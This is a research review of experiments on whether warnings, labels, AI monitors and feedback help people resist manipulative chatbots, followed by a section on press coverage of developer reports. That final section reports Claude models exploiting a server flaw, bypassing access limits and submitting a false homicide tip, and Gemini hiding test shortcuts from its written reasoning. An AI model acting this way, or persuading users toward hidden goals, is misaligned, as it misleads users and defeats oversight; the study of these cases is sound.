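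The chatbot behaved the same way for everyone, and only the information around the conversation differed.

| What participants saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 |
| A card and a permanent banner identifying AI-generated content | 13.1 |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's position, method and instruction to conceal its goal | 6.3 |

The AI label made no meaningful difference to persuasion, and the data ruled out an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. Participants noticed the label, since 97.8% of those who saw it alone remembered it afterwards. But it gave them no new information. In all three groups, including the one without a label, 98% to 99% said they had been talking to an AI chatbot. Nearly 30% of people who had seen no label mistakenly remembered one.

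Participants learned something new from the chatbot's instructions, or at least something they had not been thinking about. Even without a disclosure, they knew that the conversation was outreach from "a campaign promoting this policy", so they could have inferred that the chatbot had a motive. Yet people who saw the instructions scored 0.71 points higher on a seven-point measure of persuasion knowledge than those who saw only the label. They also reported arguing back more in their heads and rated the conversation as more manipulative, but they were not significantly angrier. These results fit the theory but don't prove that persuasion knowledge caused the resistance, because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured these reactions after measuring attitudes.

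Participants who saw the instructions also found the methods of the campaign behind the chatbot less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it, whereas the AI label had no such effect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr see a trade-off for governments and other institutions that might want to use chatbots to inform people and build support for a policy. Institutions that disclose this purpose may persuade fewer people and lose goodwill.

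A campaign that is open about its persuasive goal might face a smaller penalty. The card quoted an instruction to hide that goal, and participants may have wanted to punish the secrecy more than the persuasion. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested the position, the method and the concealment together, so they can't tell which of these mattered. A dishonest campaign could also avoid the penalty by publishing harmless instructions and giving the chatbot different ones, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

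Persuasion fell by half, which is strong evidence that people use information about motives but weaker evidence of better judgement. The chatbot had instructions to rely on facts, and the policies had no correct answer, so some of the people who resisted may have rejected good arguments.

### Flagging manipulation during the conversation

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) built an interface called DISARM that flags manipulation in a chatbot's individual replies. They had 488 Americans ask a chatbot for advice on a topic they felt unsure about, such as managing money. The chatbot secretly tried to lead them towards a harmful belief, for example by encouraging high-risk financial decisions.

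After the chatbot's third reply, 238 participants saw a notice that it could be manipulative. From then on, a tag under each manipulative reply labelled the pressure it used as emotional, cognitive or social. Clicking on the reply highlighted the relevant phrase, named the tactic (flattery, for instance) and explained which hidden incentive it might serve. A summary kept count of the tactics and incentives. The other 250 participants used the same chatbot without these disclosures.

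People moved 15.3 points out of 100 towards the harmful belief without the flags and 3.3 points with them, a reduction of 78%. Participants who saw the flags also rated the chatbot's intentions lower, at 3.5 out of 7 instead of 5.0. Their rating of its capability fell less than their ratings of its ethics and reliability, so they seem to have distinguished somewhat between an incompetent adviser and an untrustworthy one.

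Smith and colleagues classified the 1,927 messages from participants in the group with flags. About 40% contained no resistance, 28% disputed the content of the advice, and fewer than 5% challenged the chatbot's intentions. If persuasion knowledge explains the result, it apparently worked mostly by making people examine the advice more critically. People who disputed the content also moved less towards the harmful belief, but they may have been harder to persuade in the first place.

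General trust in AI assistants fell both among participants who saw the flags and among those who didn't. Participants answered four questions at the start and again at the end, including whether assistants are honest about their aims and whether they have users' best interests at heart. Only the belief that assistants have users' best interests at heart fell significantly further among people who saw the flags. Smith and colleagues conclude that encountering a manipulative chatbot reduces trust in AI whether or not the interface reveals the manipulation.

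However, participants gave the second set of answers after a debriefing in which the researchers told everyone, including the group without flags, about the manipulation. The experiment therefore can't show how much the chatbot's behaviour would have reduced trust if nobody had revealed it, or how much the flags lowered trust before the debriefing. It does show that people who learn about one manipulative chatbot may think less of others, although a chatbot that researchers built to manipulate is weak evidence about the assistants people normally use.

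The flags were also more reliable than any a company could currently offer. In DISARM, the chatbot first wrote a private plan naming the tactic it would use, and the interface displayed that tactic, so the system did not have to detect manipulation from the text. When two of the researchers tried to identify the tactics from 100 replies alone, they agreed with each other only moderately, and an automatic classifier agreed with them little more than chance would predict. In ordinary use, such a classifier would often flag honest replies, since good advice can also contain praise or an appeal to emotion.

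Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) used a classifier in *AI Watchdog*. Their 150 participants planned a trip and researched a presentation with a chatbot that sometimes flattered them, favoured particular brands or inserted content they hadn't asked for. Without any intervention, participants followed 71.7% of the recommendations the chatbot was steering them towards. An alert at the moment of manipulation lowered this to 53.7%. Neither briefing people beforehand nor making them write a response to each alert significantly reduced the rate, but with about 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a useful effect.

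The alerts worked without making people more likely to report manipulation. Across all groups, 80% of participants flagged no manipulative messages, and awareness afterwards did not differ significantly between groups. This is a problem for the theory that people resist persuasion because they recognise it. Some participants may have seen no point in flagging a message that the interface had already flagged. Others may have become more careful about the advice without deciding that it was manipulative.

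### Warnings that changed little

People who know that a chatbot is trying to persuade them don't always resist. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 frequent readers of e-books to choose one to keep. The researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. When a chatbot secretly promoted the sponsored books, 61.2% of people chose one. When people were told in advance that the chatbot would promote some books, and saw those books labelled "Sponsored", 55.5% still chose one.

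The fall of 5.7 percentage points was not statistically significant, though the published standard errors are consistent with a fall of up to about 12 points. After the choice, the researchers told everyone which books the chatbot had promoted and let them exchange their book for a dollar. The share of people keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points, even in the group that had seen the labels all along, so some of that group had evidently not taken the labels into account.

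However, choosing a sponsored book was not necessarily a mistake. The researchers picked the sponsored books at random, so these books were no worse on average than the others, and a reader who liked the sound of one had little reason to refuse it. Unlike a political argument, a recommendation for a pleasant novel may give a warned person nothing to argue against.

Warnings also failed when an AI was helping people write. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about social issues with an assistant that suggested slanted ways to finish their sentences. Their attitudes moved towards the assistant's position, and warning them about its bias before or after they wrote did not reduce the effect.

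The slanted suggestions had more influence when people wrote with them than when they read them as ordinary text. Persuasion knowledge may offer little protection here, because people apply it to what someone else is saying, and a person who accepts a suggestion soon reads the argument as part of her own essay.

### When the chatbot is right

Orchinik and Rand, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, and Smith and colleagues tested their warnings only on people using chatbots instructed to change users' minds. None of them gave the same warning to people whose chatbot was honestly telling them something true. They therefore measured something like hits but not false alarms, so a drop in persuasion does not yet show that warnings make people better at telling which chatbots to distrust (d').

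The loss could be large, because chatbots can correct false beliefs about as effectively as they can create them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a chatbot that argued either for or against it. A fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so the chatbot that argued against them was nearly always right.

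In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, arguing for the theory raised belief in it by 13.6 points out of 100, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1 points. The ordinary version of GPT-4o produced similar results, with a rise of 11.9 points and a fall of 12.9.

Participants were also poor at telling which chatbot deserved their trust. In the first experiment, they rated the misleading chatbot's arguments as stronger and more informative than the honest one's, and their trust in AI rose more after talking to it. A warning that only made people more suspicious would therefore not obviously reduce the misleading chatbot's influence more than the honest one's. Across the four experiments, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction. This is a correlation, but it suggests that lowering trust in AI would make both falsehoods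 and accurate corrections less persuasive.

Orchinik and Rand estimated that a warning cut persuasion by 48.1%. The table applies that figure to the first conspiracy experiment, assuming the warning has the same effect whether or not the chatbot is honest, and compares the result with that of a warning that affects only the misleading chatbot. The last column assumes that 95 of every 100 conversations are with an honest chatbot.

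| | Honest chatbot: movement towards the truth | Misleading chatbot: movement away from it | Average gain in accuracy per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 12.1 | 13.6 | 10.8 |
| Warning weakens both | 6.3 | 7.1 | 5.6 |
| Warning weakens only the misleading chatbot | 12.1 | 7.1 | 11.1 |

With this mixture, the warning that weakens both chatbots prevents about 33 points of error but also about 550 points of correction. It would do more good than harm only if at least 47% of conversations were with a misleading chatbot, or if believing a new falsehood were many times as bad as keeping an old one. A warning that affects only the misleading chatbot is worth having even when deception is rare. But if it also weakens the honest chatbot by more than about 3%, the losses outweigh the gains.

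These figures describe people who were already unsure about a conspiracy theory, and most chatbot conversations don't try to change anyone's beliefs. The 48.1% figure also comes from research on political opinions, and Orchinik and Rand caution that warnings may work differently for factual beliefs. The calculation illustrates the harm a warning could do but doesn't predict it.

Some evidence suggests that the loss of persuasive effect would be smaller. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) used a chatbot to argue against conspiracy theories that participants already believed. Belief fell by 9.1 points among the 132 participants who first read that the AI would try to persuade them their belief was untrue, compared with 10.9 points among 333 who had not read this. The estimated loss of 1.8 points could easily be due to chance, and the researchers calculate a probability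 of at least 97% that the chatbot kept half or more of its effect after the disclosure.

Good evidence also swayed people who distrusted AI. When Costello, Pennycook and Rand combined three experiments, they found that the conversations lowered belief more among people who trusted AI more, but still lowered it by 10.7 points among people whose trust was one standard deviation below average.

This result and the halving that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found might suggest that people who know a chatbot is meant to persuade them resist policy advocacy but still accept sound corrections. However, the two disclosures were very different. Participants in the conspiracy experiment did not read that the chatbot might be selective or had instructions to hide its goal, and the introduction even described it as "neutral and non-judgmental". A warning that AI can deceive might have reduced the honest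 chatbot's effect much more.

Changing the chatbot can weaken deceptive persuasion without weakening honest persuasion, and it has done so more clearly than any of these warnings. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate information, its effect when promoting conspiracy theories fell to 4.6 points, while its effect when correcting them stayed at 11.0. The remaining effect came partly from true facts arranged to suggest a false conclusion, which a user warned only about false statements would have trouble noticing.

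### Testing a warning on honest and deceptive chatbots

An experiment could settle this question by randomly assigning people to an honest or a deceptive chatbot and randomly warning half of each group. If the warning reduced both chatbots' influence equally, it would have produced blanket distrust. If it reduced only the deceptive chatbot's influence, or reduced it much more than the honest one's, it would have helped people calibrate their trust.

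*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) came closest to this design. Its 120 participants each made four decisions with an AI's help, such as choosing a job candidate or an investment. In two decisions, the AI had a hidden goal that conflicted with the participant's interests, and in the other two it was honest. For half the participants, a second AI monitored the conversation and privately advised the participant when it flagged possible manipulation.

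AIs with a hidden goal steered people to the intended decision 65.4% of the time without this monitor and 30.4% of the time with it. Honest AIs also lost influence, but much less. Among people helped by an honest AI, the share who made the appropriate decision was 8.6 percentage points lower with the monitor.

The monitor seems to have helped people tell honest AIs from those with hidden goals, as well as making them more suspicious. If 80% to 90% of people made the appropriate decision with an honest AI and no monitor, d', a measure of how well people tell the two apart, rose by about 0.5 to 0.6. But assuming both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the monitor would prevent more bad decisions than it caused only if AIs with hidden goals were involved in at least a fifth of decisions. Each of the study's percentages rests on only about 120 decisions, so the harm to decisions made with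 honest AIs could be close to zero or roughly twice the estimate.

The monitor's mistakes show how suspicion can undermine good advice. In the hiring task, it sometimes treated ordinary discussion of candidates' strengths and weaknesses as an attempt to steer the user. In the investment task, it described an honest AI's focus on the best expected return as possible manipulation. Some false alarms did less harm. People who became wary of giving an honest coding assistant access to a folder usually offered it particular files instead, a reasonable precaution.

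The monitor didn't give everyone the same message, which is the main limitation in applying this result to public warnings. It showed a warning when it detected something suspicious and could show none otherwise, so its advice worked more like a label on a particular conversation. Part of the improvement in d' came from the monitor's ability to tell manipulation from honest help, which a public announcement lacks.

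*Train Yourself as an LLM (2026)* tested a more general lesson. Participants learned how language models work by playing the part of one in training, then encountered a persuasive AI in one of three scenarios. Across the scenarios combined, the lesson reduced the AI's odds of persuading people by 42%. One scenario was a hotel recommendation that the researchers considered ethical, and people who had taken the lesson rated its persuasion as more truthful. They may have become better at recognising fair persuasion, but the combined result doesn't show whether they also became less willing to follow it.

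No published experiment seems to have given the same warning to users of both honest and deceptive chatbots. Such an experiment would need questions with known answers, so that researchers could tell who was right to change their mind. It would also need two kinds of honest chatbot, one that only informs and one that openly argues for a true conclusion. Otherwise, researchers could not tell whether the warning made people suspicious of deception or of persuasion in general.

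Such an experiment would need about 1,300 people in four equal groups, if answers varied as much as in the first conspiracy experiment. That would usually be enough to distinguish a warning that halves only the deceptive chatbot's influence from one that halves both chatbots' influence. Adding the second kind of honest chatbot would require more people. If only 5 in 100 conversations were misleading, showing that a warning is safe would take more than 100,000 people, because the researchers would have to rule out a loss of about 3% in the honest chatbot's influence.

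## Distrust that does not change reliance, and what feedback adds

A warning that makes people distrust a chatbot protects them only if they then act differently, and many people already doubt AI but rely on it anyway. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) surveyed 666 current and would-be investors aged 18 to 40 in July 2026 for *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*. According to International Adviser's *Young investors placing too much trust in AI, FCA says*, 73% accepted that AI can give inaccurate information, but 38% were happy to make an investment decision based solely on its output, so at least 11% held both views.

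### Preferring a human but following the AI

Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes of City, University of London, compared people's preferences with their choices in two experiments with 138 and 578 participants (Musso, 2023, *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*). Participants played an investment game with money at stake. In each of 26 or 32 rounds, they chose an amount to invest, received advice from an AI or a human, and then chose a final amount. Musso and Kappes calculated the weight of advice, which is the change in the investment divided by the gap between the first amount and the advised one. The average weight in the first experiment was 0.43, equivalent to starting at £100, being advised to invest £200 and settling on £143.

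Participants averaged 56.78 on a scale from 0 (a strong preference for an AI adviser) to 100 (a strong preference for a human), yet they gave AI advice about as much weight as human advice. Kappes and colleagues have now run three studies with more than 1,250 people. A German news report on the research, pressetext's *KI-Skeptiker nicht vor deren Einfluss geschützt* (2026), also concludes that disliking AI does not reduce its influence on people's decisions.

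That conclusion is a little too strong for the first two experiments. The average of 56.78 is close to indifference, so most of these people were hardly averse to AI. Those who strongly preferred one kind of adviser gave its advice more weight. A warning that makes people slightly more averse to AI may therefore not change their decisions, but one that creates a strong aversion might well do so.

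Distrust may also affect whom people consult more than how they use the advice they get. *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025) reports three experiments in which 1,176 people received investment recommendations from ChatGPT or a financial professional. They followed ChatGPT's recommendations more often, but when they could choose an adviser, most picked the professional. Someone who never consults a chatbot misses its good advice along with the bad, and an experiment that gives everyone the advice can't measure this avoidance.

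Doubt can also show up as hesitation. In the first experiment in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, participants took longer to accept advice from an algorithm than from a human, but agreed with both equally often. The researchers' model suggests that people wanted more evidence before accepting or rejecting the algorithm's advice.

Higher trust doesn't always change decisions either. Cheung (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, reports that participants rated AI advisers as more trustworthy and convincing than human ones, but that donations to charity did not differ between those who had talked to an AI, a human or nobody. Since neither adviser affected donations, this is weak evidence about how trust affects people who do take advice.

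Positive attitudes to AI do sometimes go with worse judgement. Lancaster University's *Why relying on AI may lead to poor decision making* describes an experiment in which people judged whether faces were real or synthetic. Among participants with AI guidance, those with more positive attitudes to AI did worse. There was no such link among participants with human guidance. The researchers did not assign the attitudes, so the result doesn't show that making people more negative about AI would improve their judgement.

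*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) found that a chatbot had just as much influence on people's choice of fund even when the researchers presented it as a bank's and disclosed that the bank had an interest in the choice. Participants chose between two virtual index funds, one strictly better than the other. A chatbot promoting the better fund raised the share who chose it by more than 20 percentage points, and a chatbot promoting the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30. The study had 3,700 participants, according to the University of Bayreuth's *How AI Influences Financial Decisions* (2026).

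This contrasts with the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, where disclosing a chatbot's instructions halved its influence on political opinions. The results may differ because their participants also learned that the chatbot had been told to hide its goal. Another possible reason is that people can't tell from a bank's financial interest which fund is worse, since a bank can also profit from selling a good one.

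### Five conversations with the same adviser

Experience with a particular adviser may teach people more than a general opinion of AI does. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues tested this in four experiments. Each participant answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and facts. The questions were hard enough that people in a trial run got 47% right. Participants then discussed five of them with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again.

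The researchers told the adviser which answer to defend and allowed it to say false things. On the first four questions, it defended the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. On the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer. Some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, and others did not. The table shows how many participants adopted the adviser's answer to the fifth question, by how often the adviser had been right before. A dash means the experiment had no such group.

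| Experiment and adviser | Feedback | Always right before | Half right before | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, AI | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, AI | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, AI | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3, AI | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3, one-line hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3, one-line hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4, AI | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, another participant | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

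In the first experiment, 123 students received feedback, and the adviser's record affected how many of them followed the adviser. But most still followed an adviser they had just seen make four mistakes in a row. In the second, 128 students received no feedback, and the record had no visible effect on whom they followed. They had some idea of the record, though, because they said the adviser that had always been right was wrong less often than the other two (3.0 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.0 for both).

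Because the first two experiments took place at different times, the third randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. It also made persuasion harder by using, as the fifth question, the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. With feedback, 67% followed the adviser that had been right before and 21% followed the one that had been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

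For d' here, a hit is rejecting the adviser that had always been wrong, and a false alarm is rejecting the one that had always been right. In the third experiment's conversations, d' was about −0.3 without feedback, which is no better than guessing, and about 1.2 with it. The value of c was about −0.2 in both cases, so feedback did not make people readier to reject advice overall. It moved their trust from the adviser that had been wrong to the one that had been right, as calibration requires. Each group had only about 50 people, so the figures are approximate, but d' rose similarly in the first two experiments, from about 0.1 to 1.4.

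However, people had learned the adviser's record, which does not guarantee that its next answer will be right. In the third experiment, every participant began the last conversation with the right answer. The adviser with the perfect record talked 67% of participants out of it when they had received feedback, compared with 38% when they had not. Feedback therefore made people more vulnerable to an adviser that was honest until they trusted it. A system with a hidden aim could gain trust in the same way, by being accurate about everything unrelated to that aim.

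### Why people did not learn without feedback

Participants without feedback did notice some bad arguments. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, when the AI disagreed with them, it persuaded them 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. But those who had resisted its false arguments were apparently no warier of it later. Someone who never finds out who was right has no clear reason to count a disagreement as the adviser's mistake.

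Their resistance also depended on what they already knew. Across the four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that when participants were 90% confident in their own answer, the AI was about 17 percentage points more persuasive arguing for the truth than against it. When they were 50% confident, the difference was about 1 point. People mostly ask chatbots about things they don't know, so they will often have similarly low confidence.

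Two earlier studies found that people could learn an adviser's quality without feedback, for example by noticing when its answers were far from what they partly remembered. The questions here gave participants fewer such clues because each had only two possible answers. The researchers also arranged for participants to be wrong on half of the first four questions and for the adviser to agree with them on half, so participants couldn't judge the adviser by how often it confirmed what they knew. Ordinary chatbot users may have more clues than these students did, and far more than four conversations to collect them in.

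Even with feedback, participants had trouble working out why an adviser was wrong. In the first experiment, those who had met the adviser that was always wrong gave similar ratings to the possibility that it had made errors (5.7 out of 7) and that somebody had instructed it to mislead them (5.9). This matters for warnings about deception because a user who mistakes deliberate falsehoods for honest errors may expect a newer model to fix them, or may keep trusting the system on subjects where it has not yet been caught.

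### Hints and human advisers

The third experiment tested whether people learn from an adviser's record because conversation builds a relationship. Some participants instead received a one-line hint that stated an answer without reasons. Conversations persuaded 42% of people overall, and hints persuaded 17%. When people received feedback, a good record made hints more persuasive too, and there was no clear sign that the record mattered more in conversation. People seem to have treated the adviser partly as they would any signal that had proved right or wrong.

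The fourth experiment compared an AI, this time OpenAI's GPT-5, with human advisers who were other participants. All decision-makers received feedback. Across all five questions, they agreed with the AI 83% of the time and with the human advisers 65% of the time. On the last question, the AI was much more persuasive with a perfect record than with a mixed one, but a human adviser's record made no significant difference.

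Jones and colleagues suggest that the human advisers often couldn't explain even a correct answer convincingly. When arguing for the truth, the advisers made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 4.8% for the AI. They had no special expertise, so the result doesn't show that people would trust an AI more than a doctor or a financial adviser.

The first three experiments used psychology undergraduates at one institution, averaging about 21 years old. The fourth recruited 386 Americans online, averaging 37 years old, 263 of whom made decisions. It confirmed that people outside a university also use an AI's record when they receive feedback. But it had no group without feedback, so the evidence that people fail to learn without feedback comes entirely from students.

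### Losing the option of "I don't know"

A user who can't judge an adviser can still decline to answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people in which access to an AI almost eliminated this response. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. The researchers chose details that rarely appear in online text, and the model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got them wrong.

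In the first experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could ask the AI declined 6%. In a repeat that used answers the model had already generated, the shares were 44% and 3%. The other three experiments added payments for half the participants, who gained ten cents for each correct answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one and neither gained nor lost for declining.

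| | No AI | No AI, money at stake | AI | AI, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2: declined to answer | 17% | 21% | 1% | 2% |
| Study 2: answered correctly | 28% | 33% | 10% | 17% |
| Study 3: declined to answer | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
| Study 3: answered correctly | 28% | 27% | 11% | 16% |
| Study 4: declined to answer | 35% | 39% | 1% | 7% |
| Study 4: answered correctly | 27% | 27% | 7% | 14% |

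In studies 2 and 3, participants chose whether to ask the AI. In study 4, its answer appeared automatically, as AI summaries now do in search engines, and the effect was about as large.

Putting money at stake helped a little. In study 3, where a reminder of the payments came with every question, participants consulted the AI on 4.5 of the six questions when money was at stake and 5.3 when it was not. With money at stake, they also gave more correct answers and declined more often, though still far less often than people without AI. At the rates in the table, participants with AI and money at stake would lose about 36 cents on the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for those without AI.

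Their confidence helps explain why the money had so little effect. Under this payment rule, a person gains on average by answering if the chance of being right is above 50%. In study 2, participants with AI and money at stake had an average confidence of 73.5 out of 100 in their answers, although they were right only 17% of the time. Many of them would have expected to gain by answering. People without AI were much better calibrated, with an average confidence of 37.7 and 33% of their answers correct. A financial penalty gives people a reason to be careful, but it doesn't give them evidence that this particular adviser is wrong. The procedure that Marcoccia and colleagues describe included no feedback between questions that could have provided that evidence.

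These experiments show how people behave with an AI that is nearly always wrong, which is not what most users face. If an AI usually knows the answer, it is sensible for people using it to say "I don't know" less often. Participants could not have known that film details were a weak point for this model. When the researchers tried some of the questions on three stronger models, all three failed the hardest one but were often right on the others. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people stop answering "I don't know" as readily when the AI's advice is usually correct.

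### Feedback compared with a warning

A general warning applies equally to every adviser, whereas feedback shows a user which adviser has been wrong and on which question. That difference could explain why disclaimers have had mixed results while feedback raised d' in these experiments. It also fits the results for prebunking games, where players came to trust accurate news more after exercises with feedback on their mistakes.

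None of the feedback studies tested a public warning, however, so the comparison is indirect. Jones and colleagues came closest when they told participants before the conversations that "the advisor may not always be correct" and asked them to think critically. Participants in the second experiment had read this, yet 89% of the time they still followed the adviser that had given four wrong answers. But every group received the reminder, so it may have reduced reliance from an even higher level. Measuring its effect would require randomly assigning both the warning and the feedback, which would also show whether a warning helps people learn faster from the mistakes they see.

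Feedback can also make people too suspicious. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* reviews research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice more readily than a human's, particularly after seeing the algorithm err. People who expect a machine to be perfect may take one error as proof that it is useless. If the machine is still more accurate than they are, abandoning it is underreliance. The students who kept following an adviser after four errors show that this reaction is not universal.

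### Where feedback is missing

Outside an experiment, users rarely find out quickly whether an answer was right. Jones and colleagues point out that feedback on financial, dietary or career advice may be delayed, which makes it hard to learn from. A failed job application could have many causes besides a chatbot's suggestions, and questions about history, relationships or politics may never have a settled answer.

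Feedback can be misleading. In *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice*, people who saw how their investments were doing along the way became less inclined to favour the AI's advice, because the outcomes distracted them from the quality of the recommendations. Short-term results depend partly on luck, so they don't reliably show whether an investment was sound.

Rare deception is hard to notice even with perfect feedback. If an assistant deceives a user in 5 of every 100 answers, at random, the user needs to learn the truth about 14 answers to have a 50% chance of catching a deception at least once, and about 59 to have a 95% chance. Someone who learns the truth about only one answer in ten would need roughly 600 answers for a 95% chance.

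A hidden aim makes this worse because it does not produce deceptive answers at random. Suppose an assistant gives 90 honest answers on subjects the user can check, such as recipes and spreadsheet formulas, and 10 slanted ones about which political party manages the economy better. A user who checks everything they can will find no errors. Judging by the third experiment, that record would make the slanted answers more persuasive.

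## How the public receives developers' reports of deceptive models

Users rarely find out for themselves that a model has misled them, so the public learns much of what it knows about deceptive models from the companies that build them. Those companies can search test records and the models' written reasoning, which outsiders seldom see. In October 2026, Anthropic and Google each published an account of models behaving in ways the company had not intended.

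### The false murder tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of action that Claude models took on real websites. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, bypassed restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to escape limits on its web access. Anthropic wrote that the cases it had identified to date "had minimal real-world impact" and considered them significantly less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September.

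A police tip form attracted most of the attention. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page, about an unsolved murder, included the form. Claude wrote on it that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description. Anthropic had told Claude never to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) notes that these instructions did not rule out submitting forms. The tip went to spam and never reached homicide investigators.

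Philadelphia police objected that an AI system had presented invented information as if it came from someone with knowledge of a murder. Anthropic thought Claude had only been producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone, but said its view might change. Both descriptions can be right, because the invented tip could have misled a detective whether or not Claude had any aim beyond finishing its task. But they give readers different reasons for caution. A model that fills in forms carelessly needs supervision on websites, while one that lies to the police to achieve a goal may also lie elsewhere.

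Landymore (2026), in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*, and CBS News, in *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026), wrote before Anthropic's report came out and had only the police account. Landymore compared the model to "an unscrupulous prankster" and wrote that the police had called the blunder "unacceptable", but the police had used that word for the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip. TechRadar also applies the word to the model's behaviour in the headline of *Anthropic's AI submitted a false tip-off about an unsolved murder*.

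This change hides the more useful fact that most of the delay came from Anthropic not noticing the tip. Claude submitted it on 18 July, Anthropic found it 72 days later, on 28 September, and the police heard about it on 7 October. This is a good reason to doubt how quickly the company would notice other incidents, but a reader who hears only that the model misbehaved won't learn about the delay.

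Outlets that did have the report omitted or changed other details. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes AI models "manipulating government and other websites" but omits Anthropic's statements about the minimal impact and lower severity. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), a story from the news agency AFP, includes both statements but lists the White House among the organisations "impacted", whereas Anthropic wrote that it had briefed the White House.

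*Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* ("Anthropic cannot reliably control its AI agents"; Сизов, 2026) is a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch story. The headline is blunter than anything in Anthropic's summary, but it is a fair reading, because Anthropic had turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

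Anthropic claimed minimal impact only for the cases it had "identified to date", but The Straits Times applied the claim to the newly revealed incidents without that limit, which made the news sound better. The limit matters because Anthropic took ten weeks to find one false tip and may well have missed others. These stories are too few to show how often the press distorts such reports, and nobody seems to have tested what their readers came to believe.

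### The shortcuts a model stopped mentioning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating, such as a shortcut that passes a test without doing the task. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) disclosed that Google had accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning during a training run. The shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

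A short summary of this result could mislead in either direction. "Shortcuts fell by 61%" would make a warning sound like good news. "Google's AI learned to hide its cheating" would imply an intention to hide, which these figures don't establish. It would also omit the training mistake and Google's reason for reporting the episode, which was to explain why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

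A training run affects nobody outside the company, so no outside party, such as a police department, could give a rival account. The press also had many other findings to choose from. Decrypt's headline, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), came from Google's assessment that AI had not significantly accelerated its research. The full alignment assessment, which covers cheating and similar behaviour, does not appear until page 90 of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

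The training error is a reason to doubt that a model didn't cheat just because its written reasoning doesn't mention cheating. Tests that check what a model did don't have this weakness. Dragan and Popa also reported that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it, although it tried to game its grading in rare cases during training. A reader with calibrated trust would ask whether the sabotage tests checked the model's actions or only its reasoning, while a reader with blanket distrust would dismiss the tests because they came from Google.

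### Why people might disbelieve accurate safety information

A warning about a dangerous model can sound like marketing, because a model that can outwit its testers must be capable. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) described an Anthropic test in which Claude kept warning about a failed safety test after a fictional version of the company's chief executive told it to stop. The Bureau noted that researchers deliberately construct such scenarios, which raises questions about the company's incentives and what the findings can prove. The lead researcher said they still expose serious gaps in control and accountability.

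A constructed test can show that a model is capable of disobeying, but not how often it would do so in ordinary use. In this test, Claude disobeyed in order to "do the right thing", which is unusually flattering for a warning. Readers have some grounds to suspect an advertisement, but those who do may also dismiss the real problem, which is that the model ignored an instruction from the top of the company.

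People may also suspect that a company is protecting itself, which is more reasonable for some statements than for others. Anthropic had little to gain from inventing a story about a false police tip, so its admission is easy to believe. It had more to gain from describing the impact as minimal, so that claim needs more support.

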